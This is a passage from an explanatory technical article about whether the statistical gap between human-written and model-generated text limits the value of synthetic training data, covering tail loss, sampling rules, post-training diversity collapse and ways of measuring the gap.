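# Does a statistical gap between human and model-generated data limit what synthetic data can teach?

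## What is the disagreement about?

Synthetic data is training material that a model produced in whole or in part. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now routinely add it to the text written by people (human text) on which their models train. Generated text is more predictable and less varied than human text, and it leaves out rare material. Researchers disagree over whether this statistical difference (*the gap*) limits what a model can learn from generated data.

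Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made the pessimistic case in an October 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy said that people gain knowledge from a book by thinking about it and discussing it with friends, while a model in training only predicts the next word. He argued that training the model on its own reflections about each chapter would not fix this, because model samples are "silently collapsed". Any single reflection looks fine, but ten of them come out much the same, because together they cover a tiny part of the possible thoughts about the chapter. He said that a model that keeps training on them gets worse.

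Developers, meanwhile, pretrain on large amounts of generated text and report gains from it. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a data effort that produced over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them in rewritten web pages. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports that rewriting a small human corpus yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating it.

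Karpathy's example was that ChatGPT "only has like three jokes", which slightly exaggerates how repetitive the early ChatGPT was. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked it for a joke a thousand times and collected 1,008. The same 25 jokes made up over 90% of them, and the top four accounted for 502. The repetition has persisted. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows ten answers to the request "Tell me a funny joke", seven of which are the same two jokes. One of the two, about scientists who don't trust atoms, was already in ChatGPT's top four in 2023. Model-generated stories are repetitive too. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sent bare requests such as "Write a story" to four of the smaller models available that spring and gathered 20,000 stories. At least one of the same eleven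 words appeared in 88.3% of them, and more than half featured a lighthouse.

The observation holds up well, but the inference that training on such text must fail is less secure. When Patel pressed him, Karpathy said he had not run the experiments and did not know whether the problem was "super fundamental". He thought developers could probably push a model towards more varied output, at the risk that it drifts into strange vocabulary. Some who build these datasets accept the diagnosis and treat it as an engineering problem. Marah Abdin, first author of the technical report on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, warned in a talk, *Entropy by Design* (2025), that a poorly constructed generation process stops adding variety and its outputs come to resemble one another. She proposed designing variety into the process from the start.

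### Probability, rare words and scaling

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and the product of these probabilities along a passage is the passage's probability. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probability to a huge corpus. *Post-training* is a shorter stage that follows and uses example dialogues and feedback to turn the model into an assistant. To generate text, software draws a token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. There would be no statistical gap between human and generated text if the model's distribution exactly matched that of human text and the software drew each token according to its probability.

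Pretraining reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average. If a model gives the four tokens of "Rain fell all night" the probabilities 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the negative natural logarithms are 2.08, 1.39, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token were "Tuesday" instead, with a probability of 1/32, the perplexity would rise to 8. A text with low perplexity was easy for the model to predict, but it isn't necessarily good.

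Much of the difficulty of predicting human text comes from rare items, which together make up a large share of the text. Word frequencies roughly follow *Zipf's law*, in which the *i*-th most common word has probability p_i ∝ i^(−β), with β close to 1. With β = 1 and a vocabulary of a million words, the word at rank 100,000 appears about once in 1.4 million words, roughly the length of a dozen novels. Yet the words rarer than that one account for 16% of the text. Rare words, along with rare facts, styles and ideas, form the *tail*.

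A generator (the model that produces the synthetic data) can damage the tail by dropping everything beyond some rank (*tail cutting*) or by keeping every item but producing the rare ones too seldom (*tail narrowing*). Raising β from 1 to 1.2 in the example removes no word from the vocabulary, but it reduces the share of text beyond rank 100,000 from 16% to 3.5%.

Model-generated poetry looks more like a case of narrowing. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write 1.1 million poems and counted how many poems each word appeared in. The most common 1% of words made up between 46% and 62% of these appearances, depending on the model, against 25% in a collection of published human poems. Part of that difference arises because the human collection held only 1,442 poems. In a larger collection, the top 1% contains more words and covers more of the text,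 even if the poets' habits are identical. The generated poems did contain a long tail of unusual words and rhymes, but the models used them very little.

One more piece of theory explains both why developers want generated text and what a limit on it would look like. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or the computing power spent. For data, a common form is

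L(D) = E + B / D^α

where D is the number of training tokens and E, B and α are constants. With α = 0.3, ten times as much data halves the second term. No amount of data touches E, which is therefore a *floor*: an error level that more data of the same kind cannot reduce. A floor under the error is a ceiling on performance.

Eric Tramel, a research scientist at NVIDIA, explains why this matters in practice in a lecture, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026). The best-known rule of thumb is that a model makes the best use of a given amount of computing with about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. Many developers use far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Human text is finite, and repeating it more than about four times degrades results. The research institute Epoch AI predicted that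 new text would run out between 2026 and 2032, as *Communications of the ACM* (2025) reported. Developers can add generated text, and if it only raises B in the formula, they can compensate by using more of it, but using more will not offset a higher E.

### Four kinds of synthetic data

Karpathy's argument is about a model that reflects repeatedly on one text. Most generated pretraining data is produced differently, and the amount of human material left in it varies a lot.

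*Rephrased data* is text that a model produces by rewriting a particular human document. In Tramel's example, the model rewords a sentence about California's electricity output in 2019 but keeps the year, the total and the share of solar power. A person still supplied the facts and chose the subject. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made larger changes, having models recast web pages as tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical word problems with worked solutions. The word problems add steps that the original page never contained. Each prompt still includes a different document, so the prompts keep the variety of the web, and Niklaus and colleagues contrast their method with sampling many times from one fixed prompt. Tying generated text to an outside source, such as these documents, is called *grounding*.

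To produce *textbook-style data*, the generator works from a topic or keyword rather than a source document. Microsoft trained its first Phi model, released in 2023, on about 1 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and exercises and about 6 billion tokens of filtered web data. In the synthetic part, the direct human input is limited to the list of topics and the wording of the prompt. The rest comes from the generator's parameters, which are themselves a compressed product of human text. The topics may also come from human documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025), for example, seeded its textbook chapters from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DatologyAI, the company that produced the Trinity data, argues that generator-driven methods like this one inherit the cost and quirks of the large models they use. DatologyAI has an interest in this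 argument because its own products rely on rephrasing.

*Unprompted self-generated data* is sampled from a model with no prompt, or with the same short prompt every time, and then used to train that model or a successor. The only human information in it is what earlier training left in the model's parameters. The jokes and the lighthouse stories are output of this type. Karpathy's ten reflections on a chapter come close, since all ten share a single piece of human input.

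For *verified solutions*, the generator produces candidate answers to a problem and a *verifier* throws out the failures. The verifier may be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. Code suits this method because a computer can run it. For example, when a model translates a small Python function into C++, running both versions shows whether they give the same results. People contribute the standard of correctness that the verifier applies, and sometimes the problem as well. The standard is information that the generator's output does not supply.

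Developers' labels do not match these four exactly. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, classes augmented web pages and generated solutions to existing problems as "semi-synthetic", and reserves "fully synthetic" for tasks and solutions generated from scratch. In *It's All Training* (2026), by contrast, a "fully synthetic" corpus of almost 80 billion tokens is derived mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Every token the models trained on came from a pipeline of that kind, but volunteers had written, checked and ranked much of the source material. Success with such a corpus is therefore evidence about grounded generation, but very little evidence about what happens when a model has only its own output to learn from.

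### A gap, a harm and a ceiling

People who argue about the gap may be defending any of three claims. The weakest is that a gap exists. A stronger one is that, in a given training run, the gap leaves the *learner*, the model that trains on the data, worse than human text would have. The strongest is that the gap limits how good the learner can get, no matter how much generated data it trains on.

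An invented example shows the difference between a gap, a harmful gap and a ceiling. Suppose people use the word "ouzel", the name of a bird, once in a million tokens, while a generator produces it once in ten million. Suppose also that a learner must see the word a hundred times before it can use it properly. If the learner will only do arithmetic, the gap is harmless. If it will answer questions about birds, the gap does harm, because 100 million tokens of human text would be enough to learn the word, while the same amount of generated text contains only ten uses of it. But a billion generated tokens would also be enough, so there is no ceiling. There would be one if the generator never produced the word, but it would limit only what this generator's text can teach, and adding a few bird guides to the training data would remove it.

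Real training runs show the same separation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models first on synthetic sequences that were not natural language, and then on an ordinary corpus. The gap between the two kinds of data was very wide, yet the first stage saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens of later training. The gains diminished only when the later corpus contained no web text.

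Niklaus and colleagues report a clear case in which changing the training mix removed the harm. A model trained only on generated tutorials averaged 12.32 across twelve benchmarks, below the 13.77 of a model trained on DCLM, a well-filtered web corpus. Training on half tutorials and half web text gave 14.30, better than either. The tutorials were rewritten from a different web collection, which scored only 11.82 on its own, so the rewriting improved on its source. Because the fix was to add human text, the result leaves open whether more tutorials alone would have caught up.

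A ceiling is much harder to demonstrate. Every experiment stops at some number of tokens, and a curve that looks flat by then may still be improving slowly. Some results do suggest a ceiling. The models in *It's All Training* lagged on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the paper attributes to the limited set of source articles. Further rewrites of the same articles seem unlikely to supply facts missing from all of them. When each model trains on the output of earlier ones, the worry is *model collapse*, a progressive loss of quality and of the tail of the distribution. Some researchers also use the term for harm after a single round. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a literature on repeated training that is split between warnings and claims that careful use of data can contain the problem. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI raised the opposite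 possibility in *Communications of the ACM*, a virtuous circle in which each model generates better data for the next, but was not yet sure that it could work.

The answer also depends on what the learner is for. If the goal is to imitate human text, a gap almost directly limits how well the learner can do. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the generator's. A learner trained on unlimited, unfiltered generated text will at best reproduce q. Its loss on human text is then −Σ p(x) log q(x), which is lowest only when q equals p. In the bird example, the learner would keep producing "ouzel" ten times too rarely however long it trained. If the goal is to do tasks well, this argument is much weaker, because a learner can answer a question about ouzels correctly without mentioning them as often as people do.

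Whether a synthetic dataset does better than web text can depend on the task used to test it. Niklaus and colleagues found that training on web pages rewritten as tables raised scores on SQuAD, which tests question answering about a passage, by 18.72 points over the web baseline. The same data lowered scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, from 9.25 to 7.66. They acknowledge that some of the SQuAD gain may come from format, since each generated table came with a question and answer much like those in the test.

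In a related concession, Karpathy told Patel that most tasks people want from models "don't actually demand diversity" and that variety is hard to evaluate, so the leading labs have had little reason to preserve it. He thinks the loss of variety becomes a problem later, when the labs want to use those models to generate training data.

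## Why does generated text differ from human text?

A model trained on a finite corpus never matches the distribution of human text exactly, so some gap would remain even if the software sampled faithfully from the model. Developers widen the gap through their choices of sampling rules, tuning and prompts, but they can undo many of those choices.

### What the generator fails to learn

Even a huge corpus leaves out rare items. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, work out the consequence for the simplest possible generator, one that only counts the items in its training data. Suppose the items follow Zipf's law, p_i ∝ i^(−β), and the generator trains on T₀ samples. Item *i* then turns up about T₀ × p_i times. Once p_i falls below roughly 1/T₀, the expected count is less than one and the item is probably absent. Setting i^(−β) equal to 1/T₀ gives the rank at which the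 generator's repertoire ends:

k ≈ T₀^(1/β)

With β = 1.5 and a million samples, k is about 10,000, or about 5,300 if we keep a constant that the formula drops. β is higher here than the value near 1 for words because the formula describes an infinite list of items, whose probabilities have a finite sum only if β exceeds 1.

This cuts off the tail unintentionally. The cutoff is gradual, since an item with an expected count of exactly one still has a 37% chance of being absent. Items beyond rank 10,000 make up about 0.8% of the original distribution. Ten times as many samples would multiply k by 4.6 and reduce the missing share by a little more than half, so more data helps, but slowly.

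Unlike a model that only counts, a real language model gives every token some probability and can combine tokens into words and sentences that its corpus never contained. The cut therefore applies best to things that nobody could guess from the rest of the corpus, such as the birthplace of an obscure poet. It can also affect skills. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. Large divisors are rare, because a divisor *k* occurs with probability proportional to k^(−2). After 300 million examples, the model's answers still lacked the largest divisors.

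Models also misfit material they did train on, and errors that cancel out across training runs still make each model more repetitive. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Suppose people answer a question "yes" half the time, so two answers match with probability 0.5. If half of all training runs produce a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time, and the other half produce one that does so 40% of the time, the models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

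Systematic errors can make generated text either more or less varied than human text. A network that starts training with nearly equal probabilities for all tokens produces text that is too varied until it learns which tokens are common. Skobelev and colleagues fitted small models to two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, with 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes for each language, and found deviations in both directions. Four small instruction-tuned models also deviated in both directions on real programming tasks, where the typical similarity between two of a model's solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level.

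### How sampling rules thin the tail

Because a model fits human text imperfectly, it gives a little probability to each of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Together, these tokens would appear often enough to spoil a long text, so developers often restrict which tokens the model can sample.

*Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. *Temperature*, written τ, raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely, and one above 1 flattens the distribution.

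Suppose a model must complete the sentence "On the rock in the stream sat a" and has four candidates:

| Rule | robin | wren | dipper | ouzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling (τ = 1) | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.75 | 57.0% | 28.9% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 42.1% | 30.0% | 18.9% | 9.1% |

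Top-k and top-p make "ouzel" impossible at this position, while a temperature of 0.75 roughly halves its probability.

Small cuts at each token have a large effect on whole passages. Suppose a model matched people perfectly, but a top-p rule removed tokens that together account for 3% of people's choices at each step. If those choices were independent, a human passage of 100 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing none of the removed tokens. For 500 tokens, the chance would be about one in four million, so the sampler could produce almost no full page of human prose. Individual words would mostly survive, however, because a rare word can be likely in context, as "ouzel" is in an article about ouzels. Cutting unlikely tokens at every step can therefore make rare words less frequent in the finished text without eliminating them.

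Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, so a power law p_i ∝ i^(−β) becomes i^(−β/τ). At τ = 0.75, an exponent of 1.5 becomes 2. This thins the tail, and the share of probability beyond rank 10,000 drops from 0.8% to 0.006%. Dohmatob and colleagues give the same formula but describe its effect backwards, associating larger exponents with longer tails and temperatures above 1 with narrowing. The formula is exact only for draws from a single ranked list. In running text, temperature acts on a different distribution at every token, so the change in overall word frequencies will not follow the formula precisely.

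A developer can switch all these rules off by sampling at τ = 1 with no cutoff. The nonsense tokens then return.

### What post-training does to variety

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Preference tuning* then raises the probability of answers that raters preferred over others, often through direct preference optimization (DPO). Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some test.

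The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so others can see where variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from the 7-billion-parameter versions and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The Think version, which reasons step by step before answering, kept 38% of the variety of the base model (the model before post-training), and the Instruct version, which answers directly, kept 34%. Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

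The training examples seem to matter as much as the method. The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples that two other models had written. Training on generated text thus caused much of the narrowing in a model that might itself be used to generate training data. The Instruct model started from that narrowed model, trained on examples from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference tuning then removed much of that gain.

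The loss of variety is easy to miss because it affects meaning more than wording. On a story-writing task, the Think version's stories became more varied in wording (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more alike in meaning (the average distance between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test. But 57–64% remained on grade-school and competition mathematics, and 83% remained on a test of following exact instructions. In story writing, which has no correct answers, a judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions that had kept their variety wrote stories no better than the base model's, and they solved only 50–61% of the grade-school problems, compared with 93% for Think. A developer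 can avoid much of the narrowing by generating text with a base model or a lightly tuned one, but the text will be of lower quality.

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how predictable each new answer is, given earlier answers to the same prompt, and found that variety in the older OLMo-2-7B fell at every stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After tuning, 40–79% of the questions in one test drew answers that all meant the same thing. The Olmo 3 results may reconcile these findings, since the same method had different effects depending on the data used before it. Narrow data can even produce a recognisable pattern. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse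 stories to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

Preference tuning also has a cause of narrowing in the raters themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. They model a rating as the true quality r(y) of an answer *y* plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Preference tuning maximises the rating while a penalty, with strength λ, keeps the model close to the base model. The best solution is

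π(y) ∝ π_base(y)^γ × exp(r(y)/λ), with γ = 1 + α/λ

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers at temperature 1/γ. If α equals λ, then γ is 2, and a joke that the base model generates four times as often as an equally good one will appear sixteen times as often.

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters found the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the result is better evidence that α is positive than of how large it is. Raters' preferences also cannot explain Think's large loss during supervised fine-tuning, which came before any preference tuning.

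Tuning may also steer a model toward predictable text that the base model could already produce. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of next tokens available to a model at each step. Tuning typically reduced this number by a factor of 2 to 5, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The number also dropped rapidly for a base model given a short opening in the style of a tuned assistant. Switching to a base model may therefore help less if the prompt already sounds like a chatbot.

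### One prompt, a million documents

When a developer sends the same prompt a million times, the resulting documents can differ only through the random sampling of tokens. After post-training, that sampling may add very little variety. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 of the 100 times it was asked to name a US state. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave "Valparaíso, Chile" as a random city, and that 59% of the stories in a dataset generated by GPT-4 begin with "Once upon a time".

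Information theory puts a limit on the variety of such a dataset. *Entropy*, written H, measures variety in bits, and

H(documents) ≤ H(prompts) + H(documents given the prompt)

The first term on the right is zero with one fixed prompt and about 20 bits with a million different, equally likely prompts, but the documents become more varied only if different prompts lead to different text. This is why developers insert a different source document, keyword or *persona* (a short description of an imagined writer or speaker) into each prompt. Abdin's entropy-aware design generalises the idea by treating a pipeline as a set of "variability levers", some structural and some cognitive, that its builders adjust to keep output varied without losing quality.

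Giving models personas is not always enough to make them respond as people do. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had models play people being asked for a charitable donation, and gave each model a persona matching a real participant. The models' donations still differed more from the human amounts with ordinary prompts than when they proposed several possible replies at each turn.

### Can developers restore the variety?

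A higher temperature, the obvious remedy, also makes bad tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues identify two faults that cause this. The first is that the model ranks some senseless continuations above sensible ones. In one step of a story by a Qwen model, sensible continuations appeared far down the list with senseless ones among them, so no cutoff could separate the two. The second is that the distribution is very steep at the top, followed by a long tail that mixes sensible and senseless options. Flattening it moves much of the probability to nonsense before the rare but sensible options become common.

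These losses multiply over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified case in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If almost all outputs must be valid, the effective share of valid outputs that the model covers is at most about 2^(−m) at any temperature, where *m* is the number of points in the text with more than one valid choice. With ten such points, the share is at most about 0.1%.

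They also tested how much of the lost variety was still available. They used another model to label tokens as sensible or not, and let the generator choose freely among the sensible ones for the first two tokens only. Variety in meaning rose to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for top-p. The scores varied widely between prompts, but they suggest the model's distribution contains good alternatives that the usual sampling rules miss. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking them. The tests don't establish how much of the problem comes from pretraining and how much from tuning.

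These results give some support to Karpathy's worry that a model pushed towards more variety would drift into strange vocabulary. He told Patel that "controlling the distribution is just tricky" when talking about training rather than sampling, but in both cases it is hard to make rare, good text more likely without doing the same for text that nobody would write.

Changing the prompt avoids part of this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. The method raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, post-training up to and including DPO had reduced a diversity score from 22.5% to 5.3%, and the new prompt brought it back to about 15%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot repair the loss at the sampling stage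 alone, but the change they tested at that stage was switching off Think's step-by-step reasoning, not asking for several answers at once.

Verbalized sampling asks a model for a list of answers with probabilities, and most of its benefit may come from asking for a list. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 when the model was asked for a single joke, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found verbalized sampling about as good as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and verbalized sampling covered 87.2%.

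The probabilities appeared more useful when Zhang and colleagues generated training data. They had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each type of prompt, and a different model supplied the solutions. Before training on these problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests. Training on problems from single requests lowered its score to 34.5%, while problems from plain lists raised it to 42.1% and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 45.5%. The datasets are small, and problems from single requests did not harm every model.

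Other researchers alter the model. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights to encourage unusual associations. On a test of naming unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words initially made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among them in all three model families tested. The adjustment reduced this share by 10.2 percentage points. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce several correct approaches on request, so that reinforcement learning has more than one solution to work with.

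In tests by Skobelev and colleagues, three of four models gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. Ordinary fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to the human rate. The researchers also prove that a model's probability of a match differs from people's by at most √KL, where KL is the model's excess cross-entropy loss on human answers. An excess of 0.01 thus allows a difference of up to 0.1. That is reassuring for a survey question with four options, but much less so for stories. If two human stories match with probability 0.01, the bound still allows the model's stories to match up to eleven times as often.

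Fine-tuning of this kind trains the generator on new human text, which can teach it some of what it had never learned. Changing the sampling rule or the wording of a prompt can only elicit what the generator has already learned.

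## How is the gap measured, and how large is it?

Nobody knows the full distribution of human text, so researchers estimate the gap from samples. They compare features they can count or score, such as word frequencies, so every measure misses some differences.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With p for human text and q for generated text, it is

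KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

If p is the distribution of human text and q is the generator's distribution, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over items people write. It equals the generator's excess loss on human text. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of log(q/p) over items the generator writes.

The two directions can give very different answers. Suppose people who write about a stream mention three birds, and compare two generators with them:

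| Source | robin | wren | ouzel | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Generator that drops the ouzel | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | infinite | 0.105 |
| Generator that makes it rarer | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.144 | 0.071 |

When the generator drops the ouzel, KL(p‖q) is infinite because it includes the logarithm of 0.1/0. It would also be infinite if ouzels made up only a billionth of human text, so it can't be used to distinguish a trivial omission from a serious one. In the other direction, KL(q‖p), the ouzel adds nothing to the sum because its weight q is zero. The 0.105 comes entirely from the slight excess of robins and wrens.

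Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, rejected plain KL divergence as a way to score generated text because sampling rules such as top-p make zero probabilities common. KL divergence also can't be computed directly, because it requires the probability that people would write each of an astronomical number of possible texts.

### Counting words and phrases

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* words. Researchers can compare how often each n-gram appears in human and generated samples, or measure *coverage*, the share of distinct human n-grams that also appear in the generated text. Suppose a human sample contains "grey dipper", "young dipper" and "shy dipper" once each, and a generated sample contains "grey dipper" three times. Every phrase in the generated sample also appears in the human sample, but coverage is only one third.

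Such counts work well for finding stock phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in the larger model-generated corpus and 870 in its human counterpart.

As with the poetry collections, comparisons of vocabulary need samples of equal size. The number of different words in a corpus of *n* words roughly follows *Heaps' law*, V(n) = K × n^β, with β below 1. If β is 0.5, a corpus four times as large contains only twice as many different words. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared vocabulary growth curves for human and model answers to the same questions. Vocabulary grew much faster in the human answers than in those of any model tested.

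A collection can be repetitive even when each text in it is varied. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) scores texts by how many different words they use within a short moving window. Model-generated texts averaged 43.0 and human texts 38.5. But a model may use much the same rich vocabulary in every essay. N-gram counts also don't measure meaning, so a paraphrase of an old idea looks new.

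### Predictability under a reference model

Another approach is to calculate each document's perplexity under a reference model and plot a histogram for each source. The histogram is more informative than the average. Four documents with perplexities of 5, 6, 9 and 60 have the same average as four documents at 20, but only the first set has a tail.

A perplexity score does not show why a document is hard or easy to predict. A high score may come from a poem in dialect, a list of part numbers or a garbled web page. A score may be low because the model that generated the text resembles the model used to score it. Schaffelder and Gatt scored answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a median perplexity of 1.32 for the model's own answers and 2.60 for those of other models of similar size.

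### Embeddings and classifiers

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that similar texts have similar numbers. Researchers can use embeddings to estimate *precision*, the share of generated text that resembles human text, and *recall*, the share of human text that resembles something the generator writes. A generator that kept producing the same flawless article would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

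The MAUVE score combines the two. Pillutla and colleagues embed every human and generated text, group the embeddings into clusters, and calculate the share of each source's texts in each cluster. This gives two short lists of proportions, like those for the three birds. To avoid infinite values, they compare each list with a mixture of both, r = λp + (1−λ)q. For the generator that drops the ouzel, with λ = 1/2, KL(p‖r) is 0.021 and KL(q‖r) is 0.051. The first measures what *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) calls "recall failure", and the second measures what it calls "precision failure".

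Varying λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve with coordinates exp(−c × KL(q‖r)) and exp(−c × KL(p‖r)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under this curve. It equals 1 if the two distributions match and is lower otherwise. With c = 5, the generator that drops the ouzel scores 0.915.

Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE generally rose with the size of the generator and agreed with human judgements better than earlier scores. But MAUVE only detects differences that the embedding captures and that move texts from one cluster to another. For example, two biographies of a poet that give different birthplaces will probably fall in the same cluster.

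A more direct test is to train a *classifier* to tell the two sources apart. If half the items are human and half are generated, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. Here TV is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)|. For the generator that drops the ouzel, TV is 0.1, so the best classifier is right 55% of the time when it sees one bird.

Accuracy rises quickly with passage length. If each passage mentions 50 birds, chosen independently, nearly every human passage includes an ouzel. A classifier that labels a passage "generated" whenever it has no ouzel will be right 99.7% of the time. The generator has not changed, so high accuracy may reflect long passages rather than a large difference.

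### A wide gap between two corpora

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, applied several of these measures to two large training sets, Dolma and Cosmopedia. Dolma is mostly human text, while Cosmopedia was written by Mixtral-8x7B, an instruction-tuned model. Under Llama-3-8B, the perplexity of Dolma documents ranged from 1 to over 100, but that of Cosmopedia documents was mostly below 14. Using StableLM-Zephyr-3B as the reference model instead gave histograms of the same shape.

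For the n-gram analysis, Zhu and colleagues took a million texts from each corpus and used a function to assign every word and word pair to one of 10,000 buckets. Dolma's words and pairs spread fairly broadly across the buckets, while Cosmopedia's were concentrated in a few. Some word pairs were also much more common in Cosmopedia than in Dolma.

They then tried to correct the mismatch by selecting the Cosmopedia documents that most resembled human text. Their main method, *importance resampling*, estimates how probable a document's n-grams are in human text and in synthetic text, then favours documents with a high ratio of the first probability to the second. In a plot of embeddings, the selected documents still lay apart from the human ones.

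Selection did not reliably help models trained on the selected text either. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on each dataset and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was 187 after training on human text from Dolma, 1,606 after training on unselected Cosmopedia text, and 1,757 after training on a similar amount of resampled text. Filtering by perplexity lowered it to 1,193, still far above the result for human text.

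Selection can change how often a document appears, but it cannot add documents the generator never produced. A developer could generate far more text and keep only the unusual documents, but Zhu and colleagues expect that these would mix valuable material with noise, and that only people could tell the two apart.

These comparisons have a serious confound, because Dolma and Cosmopedia differ in subject and genre as well as authorship. About 13% of Dolma's tokens are computer code and 3% are Reddit posts, and the rest includes scientific papers, books and a wide range of web pages. Cosmopedia consists mainly of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. A collection of textbooks written by humans would probably also look narrow and predictable beside Dolma, and no method of selecting texts from it could produce a sample with Python files or Reddit arguments.

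Grammar varies by genre even when humans wrote all the text. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that the grammar of *New York Times* articles was closer to that of the *Wall Street Journal* than to that of Wikipedia. Zhu and colleagues' analysis is good evidence that Cosmopedia is a poor substitute for Dolma, but it cannot show how much of the difference arose because a model wrote the text.

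### Comparing like with like

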